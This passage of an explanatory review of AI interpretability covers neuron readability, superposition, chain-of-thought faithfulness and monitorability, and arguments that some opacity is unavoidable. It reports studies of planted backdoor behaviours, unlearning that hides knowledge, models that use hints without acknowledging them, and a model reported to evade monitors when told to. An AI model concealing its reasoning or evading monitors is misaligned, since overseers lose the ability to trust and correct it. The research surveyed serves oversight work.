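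The John neuron also shows that a neuron's output can be clear when the reason for it isn't. Knowing that it adds "John" doesn't explain why it responded to a question about passwords. That requires tracing the neurons before it, and for facts there are many. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for related concepts, which they take to mean that facts are spread out but still readable. Listing these concepts is a good start, but it doesn't yet explain how the model combined them into the right answer.

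Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons picked for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has labels should therefore train a classifier, as the tests of autoencoder probes also suggested, but neurons could help when there are no labels yet. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

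The most promising application is auditing. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, and used the differences to find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted, including some set off by a secret trigger. They also studied "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead, which would matter to a regulator. But the audit needs a copy of the model from before the retraining, and it would miss any flaw already present in that copy. Behaviours added late in training can also be easier to find than natural ones.

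### What happens to superposition

Part of the dispute over Cammarata's essay, which is often taken as a refutation of superposition, is about terminology. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, a network with two neurons could represent two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the network has as many neurons as concepts and the concepts don't interfere.

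If Cammarata has explained away most polysemantic neurons, superposition loses its most famous evidence, but networks may still use it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks can learn it in training, and a new reading of InceptionV1 doesn't change that result. Cammarata disputes whether large networks behave like the small ones.

Some overlap is hard to avoid in the hidden state that connects a network's neurons. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 458,752 neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. That hidden state has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' contributions must overlap with others. Cammarata could reply that neurons with related meanings ought to overlap, and that only overlap between *unrelated* concepts matters. The neuron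 count can't settle whether unrelated concepts overlap, but it does show that even if each neuron represented a single concept, the concepts could still be mixed together in the hidden state and need separating.

Some of Goodfire's own work supports the same conclusion. Its *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that models represent many concepts as curved shapes, with the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in loops. A position on a loop takes at least two numbers to specify, so no single neuron can represent it. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will be enough. He considers the layers that contain neurons fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects to need different methods for the hidden state and for attention.

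AlexNet, an image network from 2012, provides some direct counter-evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares its neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. AlexNet predates the design changes that Cammarata credits for cleaner networks, so the result is consistent with his theory. Repeating the comparison on a current model would be more informative, because his theory predicts that neurons should do well there.

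### From described neurons to an understood model

Specialists mostly objected to what readers were concluding from the essay. *Media Monitor* reports three responses. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) summarises Nanda's complaint as being that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings, and thought the essay gave the public a false idea of the field.

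Potts's first point is somewhat weaker now, because the November papers tested parts of the hunch and much of it held up. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Cammarata is counting neurons that have a clear main function, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. Nobody has an agreed unit for that, so his figure is best read as "hardly any".

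The warning-light network from the beginning shows how both could be right. Neuron A measures how many sensors are hot, and neuron B is active when both are. Each has one function and a short, accurate description, so the network would score 100% on Cammarata's measure. Someone who had read both descriptions could still believe that the light detects disagreement, and be surprised when two half-warm sensors turned it on. To predict that, they would need to know exactly how A and B respond to intermediate readings and how the output combines them. Similarly, a list of labelled neurons in a large model doesn't explain what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

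Goodfire's best test doesn't close this gap either. Its descriptions recovered 73% of the repairable damage from ablating one neuron, but every other neuron was running normally. If descriptions replaced all the neurons at once, each layer would receive the errors of the layers before it, and the total damage could be far larger than the single-neuron scores suggest. The developer could test coverage by replacing all the neurons in one layer, then in several, and reporting the loss each time in terms of training compute.

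Cammarata concedes much of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His more defensible claim is that researchers can now do ordinary experiments directly on neurons and use AI agents to run many of them. Shone and Dunlap's audits are an early sign that this can produce useful results.

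The other main objection concerns the text on which researchers test their descriptions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want interpretability mostly for situations nobody anticipated, and asks which documents Goodfire used. The post proposes harder kinds:

- puzzles with randomly generated rules that the model has to work out from the prompt
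- strings of random words
- odd tokens or phrases known to make models misbehave
- the instructions and constitutions that developers train models to follow
- malicious prompts, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards

Goodfire can partly answer this with its third task, in which agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. Agents would be unlikely to manage that with descriptions that only summarised familiar documents. But the task shows only that a description covers something that activates the neuron, and an auditor needs to know whether it covers everything that does. Tigges and colleagues themselves document a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An agent told only about Colorado could write text that activates the neuron very strongly and never discover the tornado mode. If that mode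 triggered bad behaviour, the description would pass all three of the judge's tasks and still omit what the auditor was looking for.

testingthewaters also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues built their test of such predictions around the same comparison, and the tools they tried, sparse autoencoders included, gave no benefit. Neuron descriptions could go through the same test. An improvement there would count for more than a higher percentage of labelled neurons, because it would show that the labels help someone predict the model's behaviour.

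Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for problems that don't appear in their written reasoning and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change, such as recent incidents in which models attacked real computer systems, so it doesn't show whether neurons are readable. Both tasks need far less than a complete account of a model, and a neuron that reliably indicates one kind of bad behaviour could be useful even if most of the network was unexplained.

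## What carries over from narrow tasks to general-purpose models

The readable models that did best in earlier sections, such as the seizure score and the additive model for pneumonia, perform narrow tasks. Models for such tasks are easier to explain because the question is fixed, people know which concepts matter, they have labelled examples, and the model makes one prediction at a time. A general-purpose model that writes, reasons over many steps and uses tools normally meets none of these conditions.

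### What happens to the four conditions

The knee model of Koh and colleagues has one fixed task, so its developers could decide in advance what an explanation should contain. For Gambhir and colleagues, the task must be specified before any attempt at interpretability. With a chatbot, the user sets the task in every message, so developers can't list before release everything users may want explained. Someone who asks about a lease, for example, may want to know why the model called one clause unenforceable, why it didn't mention another, or why it recommended a lawyer.

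The condition holds again when an organisation gives a general-purpose model one fixed job. If an insurer uses a chatbot only to sort letters into twelve departments, the insurer can test explanations of that sorting as it would for a narrow model. The results would provide no evidence about the same chatbot's advice on leases.

The knee model uses signs of arthritis that medicine had already named. Nobody has a similar list of everything that matters in writing. For example, a language model's advice to see a lawyer might depend on how worried the user seemed. Gao and colleagues describe designs that learn their own list. In one, called Codebook Features, the network has to build its activations from a few entries in a learned codebook. People must still work out what each entry means, and the published tests used fairly small language models.

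Labels are hard to produce at the scale of a general-purpose model. At one minute each, a person would need about 370 years of full-time work to tag the 44 million passages behind Steerling's concept names. Guide Labs used another AI model instead, so part of the black-box problem remains in how the labels were made. The behaviour that auditors care about most is also the hardest to label. A radiologist can see a bone spur on an X-ray, but nobody can tell from a false sentence alone whether the model that wrote it was mistaken or deceptive.

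Finally, a model that generates text makes hundreds of predictions in a row, and each becomes an input to the next. Tools add steps outside the model. Suppose a model handles a complaint by looking up an order, calculating a refund and writing an email. If it looks up the wrong order, a faithful explanation of the email will trace the refund amount to the calculation, but the customer needs to know that the order was wrong.

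### Ten concepts for a diagnosis, thousands for a page

A page of 500 words has roughly 650 tokens. Steerling uses 32 named concepts for each token, so its explanation of the page can be compared with the knee model's explanation of one X-ray:

| | One X-ray | One page of text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 1 | 650 |
| Named concepts per prediction | 10 | 32 |
| Contributions to read | 10 | 20,800 |
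| Reading time at five seconds each | 50 seconds | About 29 hours |

Steerling's unnamed concepts would bring the total to 104,000. Reading only the three largest contributions for each token would still take nearly three hours. Errors also add up across tokens. If each token's explanation had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 650 were right would be 0.99⁶⁵⁰, or about 0.15%.

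A reader of a model's page about tenancy usually wants to understand perhaps a dozen decisions, such as the advice to see a lawyer, rather than the choice of every word. The same few concepts would probably recur throughout the page, so a short list of them could describe it well. But a list of topics may not explain those decisions, as with Steerling's advice on savings.

### Reading what the model writes before it answers

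Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. People can easily mistake it for an explanation of how the model works because it is in plain language, deals with whatever the user asked and needs no list of concepts. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model works.

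A model's written reasoning partly fits the definition of interpretable by design, because the model reads the text back and uses it to compute the answer. But the model can also read the prompt, so information from the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the written steps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt includes the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may give 32 as the perimeter without mentioning where the number came from.

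Barez and colleagues set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and they must follow sound standards of reasoning. The last criterion is debatable, since an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it, and Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required.

Researchers usually test completeness by planting a hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to that answer, an AI judge decided whether its reasoning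 acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to three other AI judges:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | According to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
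| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor row shows how much the acknowledgement rate depends on how acknowledgement is defined. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often found no acknowledgement that the professor's view had decided their answer. Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judging rule were used.

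Many users see only a model's final answer, which is less informative than its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. The 55.4% probably includes some reasoning that didn't refer to the hint, because the count relied on keywords as common as "source" and "evaluation".

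Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short account leaves things out, and steps that omit the hint may still affect the answer. When the researchers replaced such steps with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings. They also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, a small Gemma model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 responses. The other two models stayed below 50%, and generating more responses barely raised the chance for two other kinds of hint.

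Their distinction is useful, but the 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers 16 responses, and a patient or loan applicant gets only one. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combined addition with a kind of lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues treat this as evidence against trusting chains of thought, but the model gave the description after answering, so it is closer to a post-hoc explanation.

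### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can't complete without written reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write its reasoning out. A model can follow a professor's hint without written reasoning, so it has little need to mention the hint. Complicated misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, might require written reasoning.

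*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with clues that the model had to decipher. One gave the answer, 4,056, as 4,002 plus the length of a 54-character Latin phrase. METR chose maths problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and removed the answer options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't decipher the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly contained neither the main steps nor any mention of the clue.

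METR's standard was generous, since a model that showed the right calculation could pass even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. When judged on whether they mentioned the clue, models were unreliable even with hard clues. METR argues that auditors mainly need to detect the behaviour. An AI detector that read the reasoning without seeing the clue caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

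Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They planted an error in one step of a correct chain of thought, cut off the rest and had the model continue. The Gemma model they studied most closely reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Part of that increase could come from using different kinds of error, but with numerical errors alone the rate still rose to 64.5% on hard arithmetic. So the written steps matter more when the task is hard for the model. The pattern was weaker in a model trained for reasoning, which is the kind that most needs monitoring. The experiment also can't show whether the text describes everything that produced the answer.

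Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that it may not. A small Qwen model had to choose between ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one fact at a time and calculated

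minimum share influenced = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) / success rate with the fact

If the model is right in 50% of attempts when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, sex must have influenced at least 10/50, or 20%, of the correct answers. In the actual results, sex influenced an average of at least 19% of correct answers, yet it almost never appeared as a reason in the model's stated reasoning.

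The patient's sex had most of its influence while the model was writing its reasoning, in ways the text didn't show. When the researchers took reasoning written without the patient's sex and revealed the sex only after the model had settled on an answer, that information had about 7% of its full effect.

The results are consistent if written reasoning reveals a factor mainly when the model has to work through that factor in writing. METR's clues took several written steps to decode, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without needing one of its own. Bürger and colleagues suspect that influences requiring enough consecutive steps will be visible, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, written reasoning is better evidence about an elaborate plan than about discrimination in a loan decision. However, a model could get a perfect score on their measure by calling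 every fact important.

Even complete reasoning can be hard to use. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models 50 times from each step to see how the chance of reaching the same final answer changed. In one geometry problem, a remark about checking the setup had no effect on this chance, but a similar-looking remark about the position of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges who read the text were far from reliable at finding such steps. Reasoning models can write more than 1,000 steps, which would take a person nearly three hours to read at ten seconds each.

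Training can make a model's written reasoning more or less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to keep information about the output in their reasoning helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI cautions that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that leaves less legible traces. If models can do more of their work without writing, the argument from necessity will apply to fewer tasks.

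### Having a large model build a small one

Another approach uses an opaque general-purpose model to propose features, rules or code for a small model. The small model does the final calculation, and people can inspect it before anyone uses it. Gambhir and colleagues recommend a similar approach in science, where they think common chatbots are often better as assistants than as scientific models.

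Two models from earlier sections already follow this pattern. TabPFN, which handles only tables, chose combinations of inputs for an EBM. GPT-4.1 named and labelled the concepts for De Santis and colleagues' image bottleneck.

People can read the EBM's whole calculation, but they can't see why TabPFN selected those combinations. This matters little to someone who wants one prediction explained, but more to an auditor, who can object to a rule in the EBM but may not notice one that TabPFN left out. With the bottleneck, people can't see how the model gets from image to concept.

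A readable rule has the same problem if a language model supplies its inputs. Suppose a council decides housing applications using a published rule based on five yes-or-no facts, and a language model extracts those facts from applicants' letters. If the model gets each fact right 95% of the time, independently, all five are right for 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of applicants. The council would judge almost a quarter of applicants on at least one wrong fact, even though the rule is readable. Showing applicants the extracted facts would let them correct the mistakes.

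Code has a similar weak point. Young describes an earlier framework, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. The program produces the answer, so the explanation is faithful, but the translation can be wrong. If a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount, the original price was 40 / 0.8 = £50. A model might write 40 × 1.2, which gives £48. Anyone who knows how discounts work can find the error in the code, but the code doesn't show why the model made it.

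Young also notes that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that people can't translate into symbols. For example, no short program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Building a small model works because it restores the conditions of a narrow task. The small model can therefore replace a general-purpose model in some jobs, but it doesn't make the general-purpose model easier to understand.

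### The largest settings so far

Gao and colleagues find that most interpretable designs for language models have had tests only at small or moderate scale. The table covers the designs from this and earlier sections. A design counts as working if people could read the part it is supposed to make readable and the model remained useful for its task, even if it lost some accuracy:

| Design | Largest setting in which it has worked | What stayed hard to read or check |
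|---|---|---|
| Rule lists and point scores | One risk at a time, as in a seizure score based on more than 5,000 recordings | How experts recognise the findings |
| Additive models | Tests on 300 tables, each with one outcome to predict | Large numbers of paired inputs |
| Concept bottlenecks for images | 1,000 categories of photograph, with 2,648 concepts | The step from image to concept |
| Prototype networks | 200 bird species | Why the network finds two patches similar |
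| B-cos networks | 1,000 categories of photograph | What happens when the image changes |
| Readable last step on an existing image network | About 210,000 mammograms | The image network |
| Concept layer in a language model | Steerling-8B, with eight billion weights | The 32 layers below the concepts |
| Language models with few nonzero weights | Short Python tasks, with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for complicated behaviour |
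| Language models with few active neurons | Models with up to 40 layers; the gain was uncertain at 50 billion weights | Weak activations, which mix unrelated concepts |
| Written reasoning | Large commercial models using clues that they had to decode in writing | Influences that need no written steps |
| Small models built with a larger one's help | Small regression tables, where the larger model played no part in predictions | Why the larger model proposed those features |

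## Whether some opacity is unavoidable

Every design so far has left some part of the model hard to read. Better methods may eventually make those parts readable, but some researchers argue that capable models will always be partly opaque.

### A full description would be too long to read

The simplest argument that some opacity is unavoidable is that an advanced model contains too much information for anyone to read a complete description of it. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that such a model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can grasp and work with is perhaps a paragraph long. They argue that if a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. The argument assumes that the model stores a great deal of information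 that nobody can compress much further, and that people can read only a little.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on made-up biographies and measured how much the models could recall, in bits. For example, it takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, to record a birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities. The models stored about two bits per weight when each fact came up 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights could store about 16 billion bits.

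One of the biographies states a woman's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work in 54 words. Given the number of possible dates, cities and other details, these facts amount to about 50 bits, or roughly one bit per word. At that rate, 16 billion bits would take about 16 billion words of similar prose. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 500 years to read them.

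Other figures give a similar answer. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks have 20.5 billion words but contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that ratio of words to bits, the description would take nearly 800 years to read. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of two to four. Real models probably store less than they could, because many facts are rare in their training text and much of the text is junk. But even a tenth of the description would take 50 years to read.

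These estimates count facts, and a long list of facts doesn't imply a complicated method. A telephone directory can have a million entries, yet one sentence is enough to explain how to find a number in it. So the size argument doesn't show that a model's way of working is too complicated to describe.

The best reply is that people rarely need the whole description of a model. Someone who asks why a model gave the wrong date of birth only needs to know about the few parts that produced the error. This reply works well for a loan applicant, but less well for an auditor who doesn't know which question to ask. Hendrycks and Hiscott stress that shortening a description tends to remove the unusual cases, which are often the risky ones.

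A computer could search a long description for the auditor, but only if someone has produced one that includes the rare cases. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at 3% or less. Chris Olah, whom Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional, suspects that very rare features could be the vast majority, and that finding them may be effectively impossible without major breakthroughs. If Olah is right, part of the description may remain missing, however fast the auditor can read it.

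### Systems with no shortcut

Two calculations illustrate Ball's own argument, which is about prediction. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, but the formula 100 × 101 / 2 gives the total, 5,050, directly. The second calculation starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and reaches 9,232 along the way. No formula for the number of steps is known, so people find it by carrying out the steps.

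Ball thinks capable networks resemble the second calculation. Training searches for whatever works, which may include processes with no shortcut. If so, no explanation simpler than the computation itself could always predict the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related argument by comparing networks to weather and brains. Both have huge numbers of parts that affect one another weakly, and scientists forecast the weather without following every molecule.

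Nobody has proved that trained networks lack shortcuts, and some evidence suggests that they have them. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which would be surprising if every step were necessary. Even if networks do lack shortcuts, it follows only that nobody can work out a model's answers to all possible prompts in advance. Anyone who has the model can still find out what it does with a particular prompt by running it.

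Even a system with no shortcut can obey provable rules. In the number game, tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number, so two odd numbers never come in a row. This holds for every starting number, even when nobody knows how many steps it takes. Engineers use the same kind of knowledge to certify, without tracking molecules, that a gas tank won't burst. Ball accepts that engineers will probably make models "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", and doubts only that they can make them perfectly predictable.

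The difficulty with this reply is deciding what to limit. Engineers can measure the pressure in a gas tank and compare it with what the walls can bear, but nobody has an equally good measure of deception. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. An auditor would still need to check that the "honesty" pattern corresponds to honesty on unfamiliar prompts.

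### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Even if a short and accurate explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and someone claims that ten of them are enough to settle its answer whatever the other 20 are. Checking this claim by brute force means trying about a million combinations of the other 20. To find out whether *any* ten inputs are enough, a program might have to repeat the check for 30 million different sets of ten, which means trying more than 31 trillion combinations.

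Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for different models. In the table, "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Under assumptions most computer scientists accept, "hard" means that no method is quick for every model of that kind. "Harder" problems would probably remain hard even for someone with a quick way to solve the "hard" ones.

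| Question about a model with yes-or-no inputs | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would change the answer? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Are these particular inputs enough to settle the answer? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer? | Hard | Quick | Harder |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | Quick | Harder | Harder |

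A refused loan applicant might ask the question in the top row. It is easy to check that a proposed change would reverse the refusal, but if the model is a neural network, it can be very hard to rule out a smaller change that would also do so. The table also includes hard questions about readable models. A person can follow a decision tree's prediction step by step, but finding the shortest sufficient reason for it is hard.

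Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is computationally hard to determine whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that reproduces its answer to one input. It is harder still if the circuit has to work for every input. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

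So if an adequate explanation has to answer one of these hard questions, no quick method can provide it for every network. These results concern the worst case, and they don't rule out a method that succeeds on most of the networks people actually train. Engineers routinely use software to solve large scheduling problems of a type that is hard in general, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that some of their circuit problems can be translated into a form that such software accepts.

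Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results shouldn't stop attempts to interpret networks. But they think the evidence so far is against the possibility that trained networks have a structure that makes these problems easy. They cite existing circuit-finding tools, which often give conflicting results or find circuits that fail on new inputs.

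A less demanding question can be much easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues consider circuits that reproduce the model's answer and contain at least one neuron known to be essential. To find one, a program can switch off neurons in a fixed order. Suppose the answer is right with every neuron on and wrong with every neuron off. Then at some point, switching off one more neuron changes the answer from right to wrong. The program can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit, though most of them may be unnecessary.

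Removing the unnecessary parts of a network one at a time can leave some behind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a toy example in which one part of a network produces the right output by itself, while two others produce identical signals that cancel out. If the program removes only one of the pair, the other's signal is no longer cancelled and the answer is wrong. The program therefore keeps both, even though it could have removed them together.

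Hadad and colleagues also make the best case that general hardness doesn't rule out practical guarantees. They used verification software to prove that the outputs of circuits in several image networks stay within a set distance of the full network's output over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits that had passed only the usual tests on sampled images could fail after tiny changes to those images. The proofs cover limited changes to known images, in networks that researchers often use to test such software. A similar guarantee for a language model's behaviour in open-ended conversation would be a much larger task.

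### Concepts that people don't have

The arguments so far assume that people could understand an explanation if they had time to find and read it. But a network might solve a problem with concepts that people don't have. If those concepts are essential to the solution and people can't learn them, no explanation in human terms will be complete.

Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, predicts that computers will, probably in the near future, produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*, 2026). He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because he thinks the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he also thinks that software, perhaps itself based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

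An early experiment in chess tested whether people can learn a network's concepts. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, and kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried to solve new positions.

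All four players did better on the new positions, which is encouraging. But if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by luck, there was a 1 in 16 chance that all four would improve. Practice with unusual positions might also have helped, so a larger study should include players who practise without seeing AlphaZero's choices. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the study provides little evidence about the concepts most likely to be beyond people too.

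Newsroom America adds that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, though it is hard to tell how complete that understanding was. Grandmasters can benefit from an idea they can't fully put into words, but physicists have to explain their methods to one another. Physics also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

A network may also have learned no coherent concept for an explanation to convey. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, describes a language model that learned from taxi journeys to give nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. Researchers reconstructed the street map implied by what it had learned and found streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. A person who studied that map would learn false things about Manhattan. An accurate explanation of the model would have to describe this incoherent map or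 explain how the model gets the directions right despite it.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the strictest version of the claim in 2009, in work on computer simulations. He calls a process opaque to someone if they don't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if their nature prevents them from knowing all of this. People think slowly and live for a limited time, so a long enough calculation is essentially opaque to them if every step is relevant.

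A large language model easily meets that standard. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing ten a second without a break would need about 50 years to work through them. But the same is true of a weather forecast, and of many calculations that nobody would call a black box. The important question is which steps are relevant. If a short description of a million steps is accurate enough to justify the result, people don't need to know each step.

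Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm a system follows. Structural transparency means knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened on one particular occasion, with the actual machine and data.

Llama 3.1 shows why the distinction is useful. A researcher can read the code that runs the model and record every activation for a given sentence, which provides much of the structural and run transparency. The researcher still lacks functional transparency at a higher level, meaning an account of the method that the weights have learned. Most people who ask for transparency want that account, so someone who promises "full transparency" and delivers a record of every activation has not given them what they asked for.

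*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should examine the assumptions and concepts behind their explanations as well as the models. For example, whether an opaque network can be understood depends on what "understanding" means. Adolfi and colleagues, for their purposes, define it as having something, such as a small circuit, that lets people describe a network's behaviour briefly and predict or control it precisely, at least in some limited sense. On that definition, understanding comes in degrees, and a network that is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense can still be well understood.

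### Amodei, Adebayo and Barzilay

In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan for models, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He also gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The company's interpretability team has since turned to narrower, shorter-term work.

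This is closer to Ball's view than it sounds. Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development among things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and he puts AI models in the same group. A scan can find a tumour without explaining every cell. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the same comparison to support their own side, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. The disagreement is over whether studying neurons and circuits will produce such a scan for AI models.

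Adebayo thinks models are opaque because of how developers build them. Ordinary training doesn't restrict how a network organises what it learns, so a tool built to expect a particular organisation may find patterns that mean nothing. Adebayo proposes imposing the organisation during training, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B.

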